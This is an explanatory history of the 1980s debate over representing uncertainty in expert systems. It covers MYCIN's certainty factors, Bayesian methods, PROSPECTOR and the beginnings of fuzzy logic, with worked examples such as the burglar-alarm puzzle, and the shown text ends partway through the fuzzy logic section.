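# How the 1980s dispute over uncertainty in expert systems was settled: certainty factors, fuzzy logic, Dempster-Shafer theory and Bayesian networks

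## Expert systems and the problem of uncertain rules

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions from the knowledge of human specialists, usually in the form of if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for chemistry and medicine, and interest in them peaked in the 1980s. Specialists are often unsure of what they tell a programmer, so researchers had to decide how a program should store doubtful judgments and combine them into one conclusion. They disagreed for more than a decade. Some kept using probability theory. Others thought it required too many numbers, or the wrong kind, and turned to certainty factors, fuzzy logic or Dempster-Shafer belief functions. By the mid-1990s probability had become the standard approach in AI research, in the form of Bayesian networks, which hardly existed when the dispute began.

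Much of the argument started from MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, divides an expert system into two main parts, a knowledge base that holds the rules and an inference engine that applies them. The engine can work forwards from known facts or backwards from a question. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", an engine working backwards to find out whether C is true will eventually ask the user about A.

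One of MYCIN's rules, in simplified form, is that if the patient has a burn, then there is evidence that the infecting organism is Pseudomonas, a type of bacterium. The conclusion is uncertain because several other organisms also infect burns. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter of the same book, explains that the experts also gave Pseudomonas extra weight so that nobody would overlook it, since its infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. The rule's strength therefore reflected both how likely the organism was and how bad it would be to miss it.

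The two specialists who supplied the early rules, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The Stanford group had not faced this problem in DENDRAL, its earlier program for working out the structure of molecules, because DENDRAL's rules were all categorical. An engine can chain categorical rules by ordinary logic, but with uncertain rules it must also weaken a conclusion that rests on a doubtful premise and combine the evidence when two rules point to the same organism.

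### Bayes' theorem

Probability theory offers a way to do both. The relevant probabilities are subjective. Each is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. An expert can state a subjective probability with little or no data and revise it as data arrive. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, a 1991 survey by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, points out that many people wrongly think probabilistic methods need large amounts of data.

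Bayes' theorem governs the revision. Let H be a hypothesis (the organism is Pseudomonas) and E a piece of evidence (the patient has a burn). The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is known:

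P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the infected patients in a hospital have Pseudomonas, and that 60% of the patients with Pseudomonas have burns, compared with 15% of the rest. The likelihood ratio for a burn is 60/15, or 4, so a burn raises the odds of Pseudomonas from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. In another hospital, where only 1% of infected patients have the organism, the same likelihood ratio gives odds of 4 to 99, a probability of about 0.04. An if-then rule that runs from burn to organism with one fixed strength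 cannot be right in both hospitals. Henrion and colleagues argue more generally that links from cause to effect tend to stay stable across settings, while links from effect to cause change with how common the competing causes are.

A second finding, a skin lesion, has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds can be multiplied again, giving 12 to 9 or a probability of 0.57, only if the two findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis. This means that once we know whether the organism is present, knowing about the burn gives no further information about the lesion. If the findings are not conditionally independent, the error can be large. For example, if someone enters the burn twice under two different names, the calculation gives odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 0.64, when the right answer is still 0.31.

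### The size of the joint table

In principle, nobody has to assume independence. A full joint distribution gives a probability to every possible combination of facts, and one can answer any question about those facts by adding up entries. But n yes-or-no variables have 2^n combinations, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, someone has to supply 2^n − 1 of them, which is 1,023 numbers for ten variables and more than a million for twenty. Henrion and colleagues judge the general method impractical beyond two or three hypotheses and pieces of evidence.

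Simple Bayes gets round this with two assumptions. Each patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, and the findings are conditionally independent given each disease. The probability of a whole set of findings, given a disease, is then just the product of the separate likelihoods:

P(E1, E2, …, Em | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H) × … × P(Em | H)

For n diseases and m findings, this takes m × n likelihoods and n − 1 priors. With seven diseases and thirty findings, that is 216 numbers, while the full table over the same 37 variables would need about 137 billion.

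The saving has a price. A patient with two diseases at once does not fit the model, and findings that tend to occur together count double. Some early writers also assumed, without quite noticing, that the findings were independent in the population as a whole and not only among patients with the disease. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, worked out what follows from making both assumptions:

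P(H | E1) × P(H | E2) = P(H | E1 and E2) × P(H)

The right-hand side can never exceed the prior, P(H). So if the prior is 0.1 and one finding alone raises the probability to 0.5, no other finding alone can raise it above 0.2, whatever the expert believes. If one finding proves the disease, no other finding can have any diagnostic value. Most researchers in the field assumed independence only within each disease group, which avoids this limit. Even so, Adams thought it was often unclear how much harm the weaker assumption did.

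### The early diagnosis programs

Simple Bayes worked rather well in practice. In 1968, before "expert system" was a common term, Gorry and Barnett published a program for diagnosing heart disease. The best-tested program came from Leeds, where the clinical researcher F. T. de Dombal and a university team built a system for acute abdominal pain. Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that it used Bayes' rule to choose among seven conditions, one of them "nonspecific" pain with no cause found. The probabilities came from the records of real patients. The team also checked whether doctors understood each item of information in the same way, and dropped the items on which they differed.

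In 1971 the team ran the program alongside the doctors on 304 emergency patients, without showing the doctors its output. Its leading diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The problem suited the method, since fewer than 3% of the patients had a condition outside the seven categories, but the comparison was fair and took place on a real ward.

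A follow-up experiment was less encouraging for anyone who hoped to build such systems by questioning experts. Hasman reports that performance fell significantly when the team replaced the probabilities from patient records with clinicians' own estimates, and the team concluded that large surveys of patients were still necessary. The result is evidence against basing a program on subjective probabilities, but it gives little support to the rival methods, because they too would have to get their numbers from experts.

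The program was also less accurate at other hospitals. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight British centres before and after the system was introduced. The first doctor to see the patient was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The program was right in 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, well below the Leeds figure. Part of the gap is probably because the people supplying the information were more junior than in the original study, and because doctors did not enter cases they thought obvious.

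The doctors' improvement was not all due to Bayes' theorem. Some doctors in the trial received only a structured form for recording symptoms, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With the form and a computer, accuracy reached 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came with the form, which made doctors ask the right questions.

Hospitals never widely adopted the system. Hasman attributes this mostly to time, because a prediction took about five minutes, too long for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients a day. Moving the program to a new hospital also took extra work, because different referral habits changed the prior probabilities and doctors elsewhere used the same terms differently. Attempts to extend the program to more diseases made it perform worse.

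### Why AI researchers turned away

AI researchers lost interest in probability for reasons other than poor diagnostic accuracy, and some of their objections were older than the Leeds trial. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to base AI on formal logic, considered attaching a probability to every sentence in a program and rejected the idea for two reasons. It was unclear how to assign numbers to statements containing "all" or "some" in a way that matched people's actual conviction. The information needed to assign the numbers was also not ordinarily available, so a system that required them could not express what people know. McCarthy and Hayes did accept that a program would eventually have to reason about the probabilities of events.

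The second objection mattered most to people building medical programs. Adams, who was sympathetic to probability, wrote that most realistic applications needed an unmanageable number of estimates even with the independence assumption. Without the assumption, the number was impossibly large. Critics also objected to the assumption itself, and nicknamed the method that used it "Idiot's Bayes".

The MYCIN group also saw most medical knowledge as symbolic, made up of facts and rules of thumb rather than quantities. Rules were practical too. Cohen and Axline could read and criticise a chain of them, and the programmers could quickly show them what followed from a rule they had just stated. Clumsy interfaces had already held back the early Bayesian programs, and Henrion and colleagues think the arrival of this appealing alternative was perhaps the final cause of their decline.

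MYCIN's builders first planned to put probabilities on their rules, took Bayes' theorem as their model for combining them, and only gradually gave up the purely probabilistic interpretation. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, states that the approaches dominant in AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, which seems too strong for medical AI.

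Some researchers wanted to drop the numbers. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, observed that experts will readily state a rule but resist giving a figure for its strength, and that the figure often changes with the day of the week or the previous question. Changing the figures by up to 30% made no difference to most systems' performance. Doyle proposed asking experts for exceptions instead, in rules of the form "conclude C from A, unless B". This is a good argument against false precision, but it applies to certainty factors as much as to probabilities. Doyle also conceded that some probabilities come from measurement and cannot sensibly be replaced by lists of exceptions.

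Looking back, Henrion and colleagues found that some critics of probability had mistaken the assumptions of simple Bayes for requirements of any Bayesian method. Those two assumptions make simple Bayes usable. The full joint table needs neither of them, but it is unusable. In the 1970s, builders of expert systems had no practical method in between that let an expert declare some facts independent and leave others connected.

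### The burglar alarm

A puzzle popularized by the computer scientist Judea Pearl shows what such a method has to handle. Mr Holmes is at work when a neighbour phones to say that the burglar alarm at Holmes's house is ringing. A second neighbour then phones with the same news. Either could be mistaken. Holmes suspects a burglary, but he remembers that a small earthquake can also set off the alarm, and a little later he hears on the radio that there has been one nearby.

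The puzzle has five yes-or-no variables (burglary, earthquake, alarm and the two calls), so a full joint table would need 31 numbers. It is hard for a rule-based system for two reasons. First, both calls are evidence of a burglary only through the alarm, so it is not obvious how much the second call should add to the first. Second, the earthquake report should make Holmes think a burglary is less likely, even though earthquakes don't prevent burglaries. Henrion and colleagues give an everyday example of the same pattern. A sneezing person may have a cold or an allergy, and seeing a cat in the room makes the cold less likely.

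Four methods competed to handle problems of this sort:

- Certainty factors, the method MYCIN's builders adopted, attach to each rule a number from −1 to 1 for how far its evidence raises or lowers belief in its conclusion.
- Fuzzy logic deals with vague terms such as "high temperature", using a number from 0 to 1 for how well a thing fits the term.
- Dempster-Shafer theory spreads belief over sets of possibilities as well as single ones, so that a program can leave part of its belief uncommitted.
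- Bayesian networks keep to ordinary probability and use a graph to record which variables depend directly on which, so that the expert supplies numbers only for those links.

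## Certainty factors and rule strengths

MYCIN had to choose drugs for patients with serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (Van Melle, 1978) describes its three parts: a consultation program that questions the doctor and gives advice, an explanation program that justifies the advice, and a program that lets specialists add rules. In 1975 MYCIN had about 200 rules, all for blood infections. A later version had about 500, and most of the new rules dealt with meningitis.

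The consultation program worked backwards from the question of which organisms might be present, and stored each conclusion with a number for the strength of the evidence. At the end it ranked the organisms by these numbers, cut the list at the largest gap, and looked for drugs that would work against the organisms that remained.

### One number per rule

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published the method behind these numbers in 1975. Part of their case against probabilities came from the experts. If some evidence makes a hypothesis 70% probable, the laws of probability imply a 30% chance that it is false. Van der Gaag's *Different Notions of Uncertainty in Quasi-Probabilistic Models* recounts that experts often would not accept this kind of implication, because they had offered the evidence in favour of the hypothesis and did not see why any of it should count against it.

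Judea Pearl replied, as van der Gaag also recounts, that this confuses a level of belief with a change in belief. Suppose a finding raises the probability of a disease from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability that the patient does not have the disease is still 0.5, but it has fallen from 0.9, so nobody would call the finding evidence against the disease. The reply seems right, and it means that the experts' discomfort was a reason to ask them about changes in belief rather than to give up probability.

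Shortliffe and Buchanan did define their numbers as changes, partly because Patrick Suppes, a member of Shortliffe's thesis committee, urged them to relate the numbers to conventional probability. They used two measures. The measure of belief, MB, applies when the evidence E makes the hypothesis H more probable, and the measure of disbelief, MD, applies when it makes H less probable:

MB = [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]

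MD = [P(H) − P(H | E)] / P(H)

The measure of belief (MB) is the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis that the evidence removes, and the measure of disbelief (MD) is the share of the existing belief that it removes. MD is zero when the evidence supports the hypothesis, and MB is zero when the evidence counts against it. The certainty factor is MB minus MD, so it runs from −1 (the evidence disproves the hypothesis) to 1 (the evidence proves it).

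In the first hospital in the earlier example, a burn raised the probability of Pseudomonas from 0.10 to 0.31, which gives a certainty factor of 0.21/0.90, or 0.23. In the second hospital, it raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.04, which gives a certainty factor of 0.03. So even by this definition, one fixed strength per rule could not suit both hospitals.

In practice, the specialists rarely calculated certainty factors. A few rules, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, used published statistics. For most of the others, the expert simply chose a number, most often 0.8 or 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that the number could also reflect doubt about the rule itself. A factor of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly definite 20%, or that the expert was only 20% sure there was any connection.

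### Combining the numbers

Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, works through the method with the burglar alarm. The first caller, Dr Watson, is a known practical joker, and the second, Mrs Gibbons, is more reliable. Three rules describe the case:

- If Watson calls, then the alarm is ringing (0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, then the alarm is ringing (0.9).
- If the alarm is ringing, then there has been a burglary (0.99).

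When two rules bear on the same conclusion, with strengths x and y, the parallel formula merges them:

x + y − xy, if both are positive

x + y + xy, if both are negative

(x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|), if they have opposite signs

The two calls therefore give the alarm a certainty factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The serial formula then calculates the certainty factor for the burglary by multiplying the rule's strength by the certainty factor of its premise, or by zero if that factor is negative. The result is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

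If a rule's premises are joined by "and", their combined certainty factor is the smallest of the individual ones. If they are joined by "or", it is the largest. Heckerman gives the example of a rule, with a strength of 0.9, that chest pain and shortness of breath suggest a heart attack. A grimace supports chest pain at 0.7, and clutching the throat supports shortness of breath at 0.9. The smaller of these, 0.7, is multiplied by the rule's strength, so the certainty factor for a heart attack is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

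The rules handle the two phone calls better than simple Bayes applied directly to the burglary. Even if Holmes knew there had been a burglary, a call from Watson would lead him to expect one from Gibbons, because both neighbours are reacting to the same alarm. The calls are therefore not conditionally independent given the burglary, and the rules account for this by linking both calls to the burglary through the alarm.

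The formula for opposite signs corrected a flaw in MYCIN's original method. At first MYCIN added up the favourable and unfavourable evidence separately and subtracted the unfavourable total from the favourable one. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the favourable total, MB, to 0.999, but one contrary rule of strength 0.8 would reduce the certainty factor to 0.199. Because MYCIN ignored certainty factors of 0.2 or less, that one rule could cancel all the favourable ones, and this occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions. The new formula, adopted in about 1977, gives more than 0.99 for the same evidence.

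Other oddities remained. Small pieces of evidence quickly add up to near-certainty; for example, ten rules of strength 0.3 give 0.97. The result can also depend on how the rules are written. Suppose A, B and C each suggest D with a strength of 0.5, and all three are true. Three separate rules give D a certainty factor of 0.875, while a single rule with the premise "A or B or C" gives it 0.5. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges both problems but reports that neither became serious in MYCIN's field.

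The group did argue about the numbers in emails from February 1976. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules, which rely on many weak clinical clues. He gave some clues strengths as low as 0.05 or 0.1 and expected several together to pass the 0.2 threshold. He had adjusted the numbers to suit the threshold and the combining formula.

Bill Clancey, another member of the group, doubted that anyone could weigh a clue without knowing what else was true of the patient. Two clues might justify a conclusion, while two others with the same numbers might not. Some combinations would make so little sense that a doctor would question the data. Yu answered that he had put the clues in separate rules because he believed they were independent. Jan Aikins worried that a doctor in Boston could not add a meningitis rule without upsetting Yu's system. She also thought that defining the numbers rigorously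 would invite specialists elsewhere to disagree with them.

### The 1979 evaluation

Yu's rules did well in a blinded test. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues asked a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules to pick ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases, with at most three viral. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

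Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater thought it was either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
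|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five specialists averaged 55.5%. It led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so we can safely say only that it did about as well as a good specialist. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. They acknowledge that ten cases is a small number, and they deliberately chose hard ones. Still, the test was demanding by the standards of the time. The raters often disagreed with one another, and two rejected MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis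 drugs in a case where most of the others agreed with it.

The evaluation provides much less evidence about certainty factors, because nobody ran a version of MYCIN with the same medical knowledge but a different way of handling uncertainty. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success to its detailed and up-to-date rules, its systematic questioning and the clinical experience behind its judgments. None of their reasons concerns the formulas for combining certainty factors.

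### Adams's critique

Adams had already challenged the formulas in 1976, showing that much of the method was ordinary probability theory in another form. If the pieces of evidence are independent, both in the population as a whole and among patients with and without the disease, then the rules for combining MBs and MDs follow from Bayes' theorem. Shortliffe and Buchanan had partly rebuilt the theory they were trying to avoid. The independence assumptions also limit how strongly a second finding can support a diagnosis. If the prior probability of a disease is 1/11 and one finding has an MB of 0.7, no other favourable finding can have an MB above about 0.04. The experts were not told about this limit when they chose their numbers.

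Adams also showed that certainty factors can put hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The certainty factor of the first is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and that of the second is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The second hypothesis ranks higher even though it is less probable. This happens because a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changed belief in a hypothesis, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how probable the hypothesis is now.

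The reversal cannot occur if all the hypotheses have the same prior. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* offers a similar defence. There are many possible organisms, so each has a small prior, which makes the certainty factor close to the posterior probability. MYCIN also looked for a group of leading candidates and did not need to pick the single best one. This defence is fair for identifying organisms, but MYCIN used the same method for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

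The serial formula was harder to justify, because Adams could find no natural set of assumptions under which it would be correct. The rules for combined hypotheses also had problems. MYCIN gave "H1 and H2" the smaller of their two measures of belief (MBs), even when the two hypotheses excluded each other and so could not both be true.

Adams accepted that MYCIN worked anyway, and thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. The Stanford group's analysis supports this. Premises were often fully certain, so multiplying along the chain changed little. Most conclusions rested on a single rule, so the parallel formula had nothing to combine. Because one drug works against many organisms, a mistake in ranking them did not always affect the treatment. Later tests also found that MYCIN's advice was not very sensitive to the exact numbers. Adams expected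 the method to fail in many fields that lacked these advantages.

Shortliffe had seen many of the same problems. In January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, he wrote an internal memo that described five alternative models and recommended seriously considering one that used priors. The group never built that model because they were short of time, MYCIN was performing well, and some of them preferred to ask an expert for one number per rule even if a method that needed two or more was sounder.

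### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

David Heckerman, then at Stanford, took the analysis further in a 1986 paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*. He began by showing that the original definition does not fit the way MYCIN combined evidence. For example, a hypothesis might have a prior probability of 0.4, with one piece of evidence that has a certainty factor of 0.7 and another that has −0.5. Under the definition, if the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's parallel formula gives the same result whichever finding a doctor enters first, as it should.

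Heckerman therefore set the definition aside and asked which quantities would behave as Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted. He found infinitely many, all of them functions of the likelihood ratio. One reproduces MYCIN's parallel formula exactly. If L is the likelihood ratio, then

CF = (L − 1) / L, if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1, if L is less than 1

On this reading, the burn and the skin lesion, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 3, have certainty factors of 0.75 and 0.67. The parallel formula combines them into 11/12, or about 0.92, which is exactly the certainty factor for the combined ratio of 12. This version of the certainty factor is the same in both hospitals because it no longer depends on the prior. But a doctor would still need the prior to know how probable Pseudomonas is, and MYCIN did not take it as input.

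The result also shows that the Stanford group had asked experts vague questions, such as how strongly some evidence confirmed a hypothesis. Many different scales meet the requirements, so two experts could mean different things by 0.6. Heckerman suggested asking an expert to imagine that the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and then to say how probable it would be after the evidence. Converting that probability to odds gives the likelihood ratio.

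The parallel formula is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent both given the hypothesis and given that the hypothesis is false. Simple Bayes requires them to be independent only within each of the listed diseases. When there are three or more possibilities, the assumption behind certainty factors is usually harder to satisfy.

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, illustrate this with three jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one white bean and one black, jar 2 holds two white, and jar 3 holds two black. Someone gives you a jar at random, and you draw beans one at a time, putting each one back before the next draw.

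Simple Bayes handles this perfectly, because the draws are independent once we know which jar it is. But if we know only that it is not jar 1, a white bean means that it must be jar 2, and every later bean will be white too. No single certainty factor works for the rule "if the bean is black, then it is jar 1", because the right value depends on the earlier draws. If the black bean comes first, the probability of jar 1 stays at one third, so the factor should be 0. If a white bean has come before it, the black bean proves that it is jar 1, so the factor should be 1.

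MYCIN had to choose among many organisms, so it constantly violated this condition. Shortliffe and Buchanan had designed certainty factors to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of simple Bayes, but certainty factors required stronger assumptions that nobody had stated.

### Why uncertain rules are not modular

Heckerman and Horvitz traced the problem to modularity, the assumption that a rule can be applied without regard to how its premise was established or what else is known. This assumption holds for logical rules. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, regardless of how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. MYCIN's builders kept modularity when they added numbers to the rules because it let them write and change rules one at a time.

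The burglar alarm shows what goes wrong. When Holmes turns on the radio, he needs two more rules:

- If the radio reports an earthquake, then there has been an earthquake (0.9998).
- If there has been an earthquake, then the alarm is ringing (0.95).

Suppose nobody has phoned and Holmes hears only the earthquake report. The earthquake supports the alarm, and the alarm supports a burglary. The serial formula gives a certainty factor for burglary of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The earthquake report therefore counts as strongly for burglary as the two phone calls did, although it should not count as evidence of burglary at all.

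If the neighbours have phoned about the alarm, a report of an earthquake should make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake could have set off the alarm. This pattern is known as explaining away. When the report is added to the calls, the formulas instead raise the certainty factor of the alarm from 0.95 to above 0.99, and that of the burglary from 0.94 to about 0.99.

The rule from alarm to burglary is reasonable when the evidence for the alarm is one of its effects, such as a phone call, but wrong when the evidence is another possible cause of the alarm. An engine that uses only the alarm's certainty factor cannot distinguish these cases.

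Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary with a strength of −0.7 would not fix this. As Heckerman points out, the rule would apply whether or not anyone had phoned, and without the calls an earthquake has no bearing on whether there has been a burglary. With the rule added, the certainty factor for burglary is about 0.96 with the calls, which is still higher than before the news report, and 0.80 without them, when it should be zero.

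A rule-based system can get the right answers if someone writes a separate rule for nearly every combination of observations, but the number of rules grows so quickly that most of the convenience of writing them would be lost. Heckerman and Horvitz write such rules for a version of the burglary example with one phone call, with strengths such as 0.8 for a burglary when there is a call and no earthquake report, and 0.1 when there are both. The number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues if Holmes had to piece together the news from a garbled broadcast. It would double if he remembered that it was April Fools' Day and his neighbour might be taking revenge for an old prank.

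Evidence from a shared source causes a similar error. In an example that Heckerman takes from Max Henrion, radio, television and newspaper reports all say that thousands of people died in the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, but all three come from the same phone interview. If each report has a strength of 0.5, the parallel formula gives a combined strength of 0.875, the same as it would for three independent investigations. The second and third reports should add almost nothing if they only repeat the interview.

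Heckerman gives an intuitive reason why numerical rule strengths and modularity are incompatible. An uncertain rule summarizes many unstated exceptions. For example, a burglar may fail to set off the alarm because the battery is flat or a wire is loose, and a single number covers all of these cases. The details that the number leaves out may be the ones that matter when another rule also applies.

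These general problems with the method undermine the hope that other people could use it with rules from any field and trust the result, but they do not show that MYCIN gave bad advice. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe himself later set out the limits of certainty factors and judged that Bayesian networks overcame many of them.

### PROSPECTOR's two strengths

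PROSPECTOR, a second well-known expert system of the 1970s, stayed closer to probability. It was built at the research institute SRI and helped geologists judge whether a site was likely to contain ore. In *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) described a way to apply Bayes' theorem to rules when there are too few data and experts have to supply the numbers.

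Each PROSPECTOR rule has two strengths, both of which are likelihood ratios. PROSPECTOR multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by the sufficiency strength if the evidence is present, and by the necessity strength if it is absent. The sufficiency strength of a burn is its likelihood ratio of 4. The necessity strength is 40/85, or 0.47, because 40% of the patients with Pseudomonas and 85% of the others have no burn. In the first hospital, a burn raises the probability of Pseudomonas from 0.10 to 0.31, and the absence of a burn lowers it to 0.05.

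When the evidence is uncertain, the basic method takes a weighted average. If there is an even chance that the patient has a burn, the probability of Pseudomonas is halfway between 0.05 and 0.31, or 0.18.

The expert also has to supply priors for both the hypothesis and the evidence, which caused the designers trouble. The example's numbers are consistent only if about 20% of the patients have burns. Suppose the expert says 10%. If a report then raises the probability of a burn from 0.10 to 0.15, the weighted average puts Pseudomonas at 0.09, below its prior of 0.10, so evidence for a burn counts as evidence against the organism. Van der Gaag explains that correcting the priors was impractical because the same statement could appear in many rules and each correction would affect all of them.

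PROSPECTOR's designers instead replaced the single line with two straight segments, one from 0.05 to the stated prior of 0.10 and the other from there to 0.31. With this change, the report raises the probability of Pseudomonas to 0.11, which is at least in the right direction. The patch is sensible, but the result no longer follows from any consistent set of probabilities.

PROSPECTOR's rules carry more information than MYCIN's. In MYCIN, evidence against a premise has no effect on the conclusion, because the serial formula replaces a negative factor with zero. Heckerman's 1986 paper has an example in which extroverts tend to do social work, and people who like backpacking alone tend not to be extroverts. If we know only that someone likes backpacking alone, MYCIN's formula doesn't change the estimate that they do social work. A method that also records what follows if the person is not an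 extrovert would lower that estimate. To do the same in MYCIN, an expert would have to write a second rule. For this reason, van der Gaag warns against simply replacing the certainty factors in a set of rules with probabilities, since the program may then rank its conclusions differently or reach different ones.

In the burglar alarm puzzle, though, PROSPECTOR's method has the same weakness. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of separate rules as if the evidence were conditionally independent, and it passes a change in belief along a chain regardless of where the change came from. News of an earthquake would make the alarm more probable, which would in turn make a burglary more probable. Heckerman and Horvitz wrote that, as far as they knew, every method that added uncertainty to rules in this piecemeal way had similar limits. Using real probabilities therefore didn't solve the problem as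 long as the program applied each rule separately.

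## Fuzzy logic

A doctor who reads "the patient has a high temperature" may be unsure what the temperature was or whether it counts as high. If nobody wrote down the reading, the doctor does not know whether it was above 39°C. This is uncertainty about a fact, which a thermometer would settle. But if the thermometer shows 38.2°C, the doctor may still hesitate to call that high, because the word is vague. *Towards a Probabilistic Semantics for Vague Adjectives* makes the same distinction with height. If we measure John and find that he is 180 cm, we may still wonder whether "tall" is a useful word for him.

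Fuzzy logic began as a way to deal with vagueness, whereas MYCIN's builders designed certainty factors to deal with uncertainty. Lotfi Zadeh of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, and by the 1980s he was arguing that expert systems needed them. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), a magazine debate by Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, contains many of the arguments for and against fuzzy logic. It consists of a critical article by the computer scientist Charles Elkan, fifteen replies and Elkan's answer.

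### From a measurement to a conclusion

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary. If a program defines a high temperature as 39°C or more, then 38.9°C does not count at all. In a fuzzy set, as Fermüller and Noguera explain in *Fuzzy Logic*, each thing has a membership degree, typically a number from 0 to 1. Fuzzy logic extends this to statements. "The temperature is high" has a degree of truth, and the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Zadeh's basic rules, with t for the degree of truth, are:

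t(A and B) = the smaller of t(A) and t(B)

t(A or B) = the larger of t(A) and t(B)

t(not A) = 1 − t(A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the degree for "high" is 0 up to 37°C and rises in a straight line to 1 at 39°C. A reading of 38.2°C is then high to degree 0.6. Suppose also that the degree for a "fast" pulse rises from 0 at 80 beats a minute to 1 at 120, so that a pulse of 108 is fast to degree 0.7. An expert supplies this rule:

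- If the temperature is high and the pulse is fast, then the infection is severe.

The premise is true to degree 0.6, the smaller of the two degrees. In the simplest version of the method, the conclusion receives the same degree, and if several rules lead to the same conclusion, the program keeps the highest degree. At 38.1°C the degree would be 0.55. A small change in the temperature reading therefore changes the conclusion's degree only slightly, whereas a program with a cut-off at 39°C would treat 38.9°C and 39.0°C as different conditions.

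MYCIN also took the smallest number when "and" joined a rule's premises, but its numbers measured the strength of evidence, while the 0.6 here measures how well a known temperature fits a word.

The best-known medical program of this kind was CADIAG-2, which Klaus-Peter Adlassnig and colleagues developed in Vienna. It gave each of a patient's findings a degree from 0 to 1, and each link from a finding to a disease had its own strength. It took the smaller of the two numbers for each finding, then the largest result across all the findings. Its applications included rheumatoid arthritis.

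Other researchers combined fuzzy sets with MYCIN's certainty factors in SPERIL, a 1981 expert system described in Saffiotti's *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*. This let them represent vague knowledge and still write rules one at a time.

### Possibility measures

Zadeh later extended fuzzy sets to cover uncertainty. Suppose a nurse says only that the patient's temperature is high. In *Fuzzy sets as a basis for a theory of possibility* (1978), Zadeh proposed that the possibility of each exact temperature is the degree to which it fits the word "high". If 38.2°C fits to degree 0.6 and 39.5°C to degree 1, their possibilities are also 0.6 and 1.

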